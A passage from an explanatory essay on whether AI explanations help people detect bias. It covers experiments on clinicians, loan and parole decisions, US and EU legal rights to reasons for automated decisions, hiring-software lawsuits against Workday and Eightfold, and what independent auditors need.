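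Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. The result doesn't prove that clinicians missed them, because someone who found the heatmap strange but accepted the diagnosis anyway would have lost just as much accuracy. The study was an online survey with only a few cases per person, so it can't show whether clinicians would learn to read the heatmaps with practice.

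Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Saliency maps also did little to help people judge Pacman agents in Huber and colleagues' study.

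### Warning people about the bias

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do better when told that the model is biased. They asked 350 lay people to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The applicants came from the records of Prosper, a US lending site, but the researchers gave each one an invented gender or college. They arranged the data so that women repaid late more often, then trained models on it. Some participants worked with a model that used gender. Others worked with a model that used college, and attending a women's college counted against the applicant.

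Each participant judged ten applicants, read a warning and judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The warning gave the model's approval rates for men and women and said that they failed the 80% rule, the usual minimum for the adverse impact ratio. Some participants who used the college model also saw a chart of which colleges were mostly attended by women. Half the conditions included explanations, shown as bars, of how each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

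The table shows the statistically significant effects. For the college model, the warning is the version with the chart. "More equal" means people's approval rates for women moved closer to their rates for men.

| Change | Gender model: seen as unfair | Gender model: decisions | College model: seen as unfair | College model: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | More | Less equal | No effect | Less equal |
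| Warning, for people without explanations | No effect | No effect | More | No effect |
| Warning, for people with explanations | No effect | No effect | More | More equal |
| Explanations and warning, compared with neither | More | No effect | More | No effect |

The first row is the most worrying. Explanations helped people see that a model using gender was unfair, yet the same people approved fewer women. Explanations of the college model had the same effect on decisions, without alerting anyone to the bias. In both cases, explanations also made people more accurate, because the researchers had built the disadvantage into the data, so people who agreed with the model were right more often. A real lender with biased records could see the same gain in accuracy and take it as proof that the explanations were working.

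The warning made decisions fairer only for people who had explanations of the college model. The last row suggests that the warning mostly undid the harm the explanations had caused, since people with both did no better than people with neither. In every condition, though, people's decisions were more equal than the model's.

The harm may also outlast the explanations. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which people who had seen explanations of a biased model kept making less fair decisions after the advice stopped.

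### Bias charts for parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Beside each recommendation, they showed people a direct measure of the model's racial bias, in a chart that gave the overall size and direction of the bias and a bar for each feature's contribution to it.

The participants were 48 Americans without relevant expertise, half Black and half white. They decided whether to grant parole to candidates based on real arrest records. The researchers had matched the criminal histories across race and sex, so neither could help predict who would reoffend. Everyone decided alone, with AI advice, and with both AI advice and a bias chart, in varying orders.

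| Measure | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Accuracy gap between races | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy gap between sexes | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 59% | 57% |

Daish and colleagues conclude from the shrinking gaps that the charts made people's decisions fairer. The first row suggests a simpler explanation, which is that gaps arising by chance get smaller when each person makes more decisions. Someone who decides eight cases judges four Black and four white candidates. If they get three right in one group and two in the other, they have a gap of 25 points, even if they have no bias. The study ignored the direction of each person's gap, so these chance gaps didn't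 cancel out in the average.

The chance figures in the table are the gaps that unbiased people would produce if they were right 60% of the time. The measured gaps are no larger, so they are not good evidence that people were biased to begin with or that the charts helped. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of questions made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic.

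They also report that people became better at denying parole. The share of denials that went to candidates who reoffended rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the charts. But half of all the candidates reoffended, so people who were right 60% of the time should have been right in more than half of their denials, even when working alone. The 45% may therefore be another result of small numbers, perhaps because some people denied parole to very few candidates.

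The charts had no clear effect on overreliance. People agreed with the AI slightly less often when they saw a chart, but the difference could be due to chance. They also found the system harder to use, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for AI advice alone.

The advice and the charts were simulated, and the advice was right only half the time. This let the researchers control what people saw, but it meant that nobody could make better decisions by learning when to trust the AI. A fairer test would give everyone the same number of decisions and use a model with a real bias for people to correct.

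### Why explanations fail to help

Some people trust the AI more than their own judgement. After the warning, one participant in Goyal and colleagues' study wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants who trusted AI more at the start made less fair decisions, although the warning weakened this effect. Others don't know to look for bias. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the clinicians in Jabbour's study were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. Warnings also mattered in Adebayo and colleagues' test of dog classifiers.

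An explanation can also look sensible when the advice is bad. In the biography experiment, people rated the AI a full point fairer when its explanations showed job-related words, although it made exactly the same mistakes. In the loan experiment, some people adopted the model's bias as their own opinion. When a bar in the explanation showed that a women's college had counted against an applicant, they wrote that she hadn't gone to a good college. People without explanations judged the colleges by their own ideas of prestige.

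Proxies are hard to recognise without background knowledge. One participant thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. Some people couldn't remember which colleges were attended mostly by women, even after seeing this information. Printing it next to each college's bar would be an easy improvement to test.

Time pressure probably makes these failures worse. Schoeffer and colleagues mention time constraints as one reason people may follow advice they don't trust, but they didn't test this. The failures described here occurred in online experiments, not in a busy ward or loan office, so explanations can evidently fail without that pressure.

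Finally, people may see the bias but not know how to correct for it. Suppose a chart gives an applicant +3 for her job, −1 for the size of the loan, −1 for her state and −3 for her college. The total is −2, so the model predicts late repayment. Without the college, the total is +1, which reverses the prediction. Goyal and colleagues found that some people knew about the bias but still agreed with such predictions because there were more negative numbers than positive ones. A computer could do this subtraction more reliably, and Goyal and colleagues say that developers should ideally correct a known bias in the model itself. They turn to human judgement partly because an organisation that rents a model may be unable to change it.

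## Can the people affected obtain an explanation that would expose bias?

Researchers showed explanations to the people in those experiments, but applicants turned away by a lender or employer have to rely on the law to get them. The US and the EU give some refused applicants a right to reasons. Accurate reasons can expose the direct use of a protected attribute, but they rarely show that a proxy has harmed a group, because showing this requires information about other applicants.

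### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 in response to widespread discrimination by lenders. Under the act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons in an adverse action notice. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) explains that the notice must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored and include every principal reason, but doesn't have to say how a factor affected the application.

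The Senate expected in 1976 that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions. An officer of one lender has said that this duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable saying publicly what a model relies on. That should discourage them from using features that look discriminatory, but it may not discourage them from using a postcode, which looks harmless but can act as a proxy for race.

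The first invented lender refused one applicant for short job tenure and a flagged postcode. Her notice would have to include both reasons, whereas a counterfactual explanation could leave out the postcode. But the notice wouldn't tell her how many points she lost for her postcode, or that most people in flagged areas belong to one ethnic group. The notice also has to be accurate, and Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's staff picked wrong reasons because the right ones weren't on their menu.

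The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation B, once gave lenders stricter guidance about AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told them that they couldn't excuse a poor explanation by saying their model was too complicated to understand. It also warned that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough. LIME, which did barely better than chance on large credit models, is one such method. In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau said lenders may not tick a reason on its sample form if that reason doesn't fit.

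The bureau withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the 67 documents the bureau withdrew that month. Withdrawing this advice did not change the rules themselves. A refused applicant can still argue that a notice with near-random reasons breaks Regulation B, but can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current view.

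A later rule matters more for proxies because it states that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. The bureau published it on 22 April 2026, with an effective date of 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had never taken that position in the law's nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. The summary in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) mentions no change to the duty to give reasons.

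An applicant can still learn that her postcode counted against her, but on the CFPB's reading, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not forbid a neutral postcode rule just because it burdens one group more than others. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will also stop using statistical analysis to look for such effects under the act. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). States can also bring their own cases, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

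### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case on what this means began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her the information, or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the EU's top court what the company had to do.

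The answer came on 27 February 2025, in a judgment summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025):

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how.
- It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.
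- Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

The suggestion about changed data amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company could choose one that hides an awkward factor, but the duty to say which data it used makes this harder. Under this ruling, the Finnish credit applicant could have asked the lender how it had scored him, without waiting for an ombudsman's inquiry.

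The woman with the flagged postcode would learn more than she would from a US notice, because the lender would have to explain how it had used her postcode. But she would still learn only about her own data and the rules applied to it, not about how other people had fared.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should let people recognise discrimination and decide whether to complain. It bases this on the court's view that explanations exist so that people can exercise their other rights. That is a reasonable extension of the ruling, but the case concerned a customer's right to understand and challenge one credit decision.

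The GDPR right is also less certain to apply when a person makes the final decision. An Austrian court cleared the AMS employment system because advisers could overrule it, and a lender or employer might argue that its software is only advisory.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is better suited to decisions that people make with a system's help. It covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many used in employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation, which must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't cover AI built into products such as medical devices, which comes under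 a separate list.

The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. BEUC takes this to mean that it doesn't apply when an explanation is available under the GDPR. A legal commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, likewise predicts that the GDPR will limit the article's practical effect.

The start date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act is confusing. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual, gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules that classify systems in areas such as hiring and credit as high-risk now start later, on 2 December 2027, but the amendment didn't postpone Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that dates the amendment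 doesn't address stay the same.

The right has therefore existed in law since August, but nobody can use it because no system yet counts as high-risk. The European Commission acknowledged this consequence in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), when the amendment was still a proposal. In practice, the right takes effect on 2 December 2027.

Even then, many people may have to wait, because the act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before that date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A bank that installs a scoring model in 2026 and never redesigns it might never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation, although the GDPR would still apply.

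Once the right to an explanation works in practice, it could expose problems the other explanations miss, such as a recruiter following the software's ranking without reading the application. But an explanation of the elements of one decision still won't show whether the software puts women at a disadvantage.

### Seven hundred accurate notices

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the second invented lender, which refuses everyone with a flagged postcode and nobody else.

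| Group | Applicants | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| B | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |

Every refused applicant gets an accurate notice that mentions the postcode. Two refused applicants with the same job tenure get identical notices, whichever group they belong to. A woman in group B can't tell from her notice that the lender refuses her group six times as often as the other group.

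Even if she collected all 700 notices, she would still need to know each person's group and how many people the lender had approved before she could calculate the adverse impact ratio. That ratio is 0.40/0.90 = 0.44, far below the usual minimum of 0.8.

An explanation of one person's decision can prove more when the system uses a protected attribute directly. The Finnish tribunal didn't need approval rates, because the man's score included his sex. A single explanation can also give someone grounds to investigate. If a rejected applicant learns that a gap in her employment counted against her, she can ask whether the same rule disadvantages people who took time off because of illness.

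### Two lawsuits over hiring software

A similar question about employment gaps has reached a US court, although rejected job applicants there generally have no right to be told the reasons, unlike refused borrowers. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* notes that Illinois does require employers that use AI to assess video interviews to explain beforehand how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates. But a general description given before an interview can't explain why an applicant was later rejected.

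Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin refused on 22 June 2026 to dismiss much of the case. She let a claim proceed that the software uses proxies for disability, including gaps in employment. She also rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law didn't apply to applicants and jobs outside the state. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain, but she dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

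The judge allowed the claims to go ahead but did not rule on whether Workday had discriminated. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". If true, that would answer a claim that the technology uses those traits directly, but not the claim that it uses proxies for them.

Testing the claim would require checking whether gaps lower applicants' chances and whether disabled applicants are more likely to have them. Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, enough in principle to compare groups. The comparison would have to look at particular employers and jobs as well as totals, because Sellers cites Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall figures while systematically screening out Black applicants.

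In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job seekers argue that Eightfold's assessments of applicants are consumer reports, much like credit reports. If so, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would entitle applicants to see what the company holds on them and dispute mistakes. The job seekers could win without proving discrimination, so a win wouldn't establish that Eightfold discriminates. An applicant could find a false job history in her file, but she would need other people's results to find out whether Eightfold scores women lower.

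### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor looking for discrimination needs three things that an applicant's explanation doesn't provide.

- Queries to the model. The auditor must be able to run paired-input tests on the version that made the decisions. Rerunning some past applications would help to check that the company has supplied the right one.
- Outcome data. These should cover approved and refused applicants, and where possible what happened to them afterwards. Queries alone wouldn't have exposed the label bias in the US health-cost algorithm.
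- Protected attributes, or estimates of them. Without these, the auditor can see that the postcode matters but not whom it harms.

Estimating people's group membership can make the gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose an auditor of the invented lender assigns 20% of each group to the wrong group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The apparent approval rate is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% for group A and 50% for group B. The auditor would measure a gap of 30 points when the true gap is 50.

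But if the auditor guesses people's group from their postcode, which the lender also uses, the opposite happens. The auditor assigns everyone in an ordinary postcode to group A and everyone in a flagged one to group B. Since the lender approves everyone in the first set and refuses everyone in the second, the gap appears to be 100 percentage points. Anyone who estimates race from surnames and addresses, as Blattner and colleagues did, therefore needs to check whether the model uses the same information.

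In the EU, a company may now use real data on sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity and health to look for bias, whether or not its system is high-risk. Article 4a, which the July amendment added, allows this only where it is strictly necessary and other data, such as anonymised records, wouldn't work. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out that the article doesn't require companies to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

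Two of the safeguards could hinder outsiders. The company must not give any other party access to the sensitive data, so an independent auditor might have to send the company a test to run. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy, but it could remove the best evidence of past discrimination before someone sues.

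Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain more information than the people affected. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, they can go through the authority that supervises a system to get the documentation the Act requires companies to keep. If the documents don't settle whether there has been a violation, the equality body can ask that authority to arrange tests of a high-risk system. A rejected applicant might therefore do better to take a suspicious explanation to an equality body than to keep asking the company for a longer one.

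### Trade secrets and other people's data

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what they disclose. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* mentions the risks of exposing proprietary details and private information. A competitor could copy a published scoring formula, and someone who knew which postcodes counted against applicants might give a relative's address. The records an auditor needs contain other people's debts, illnesses or failed job applications.

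The Court of Justice ruled in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

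The same arrangement could work for bias audits, because an auditor can query the model under a confidentiality agreement and report approval rates for each group without publishing the formula or anyone's records. However, someone with enough queries could build an imitation of the model, so the company might reasonably cap or log queries. Figures for a very small group can also identify individuals.

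Companies often offer their own testing instead. Workday says it tests its products rigorously, and Eightfold has published a comparison in which its product did well. But a company that audits itself produces the evidence, judges it and decides what to do about it, and nobody outside can force a change. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* calls this a central weakness of leaving explanations to developers. Giving an independent auditor confidential access would address it without revealing the model to competitors.
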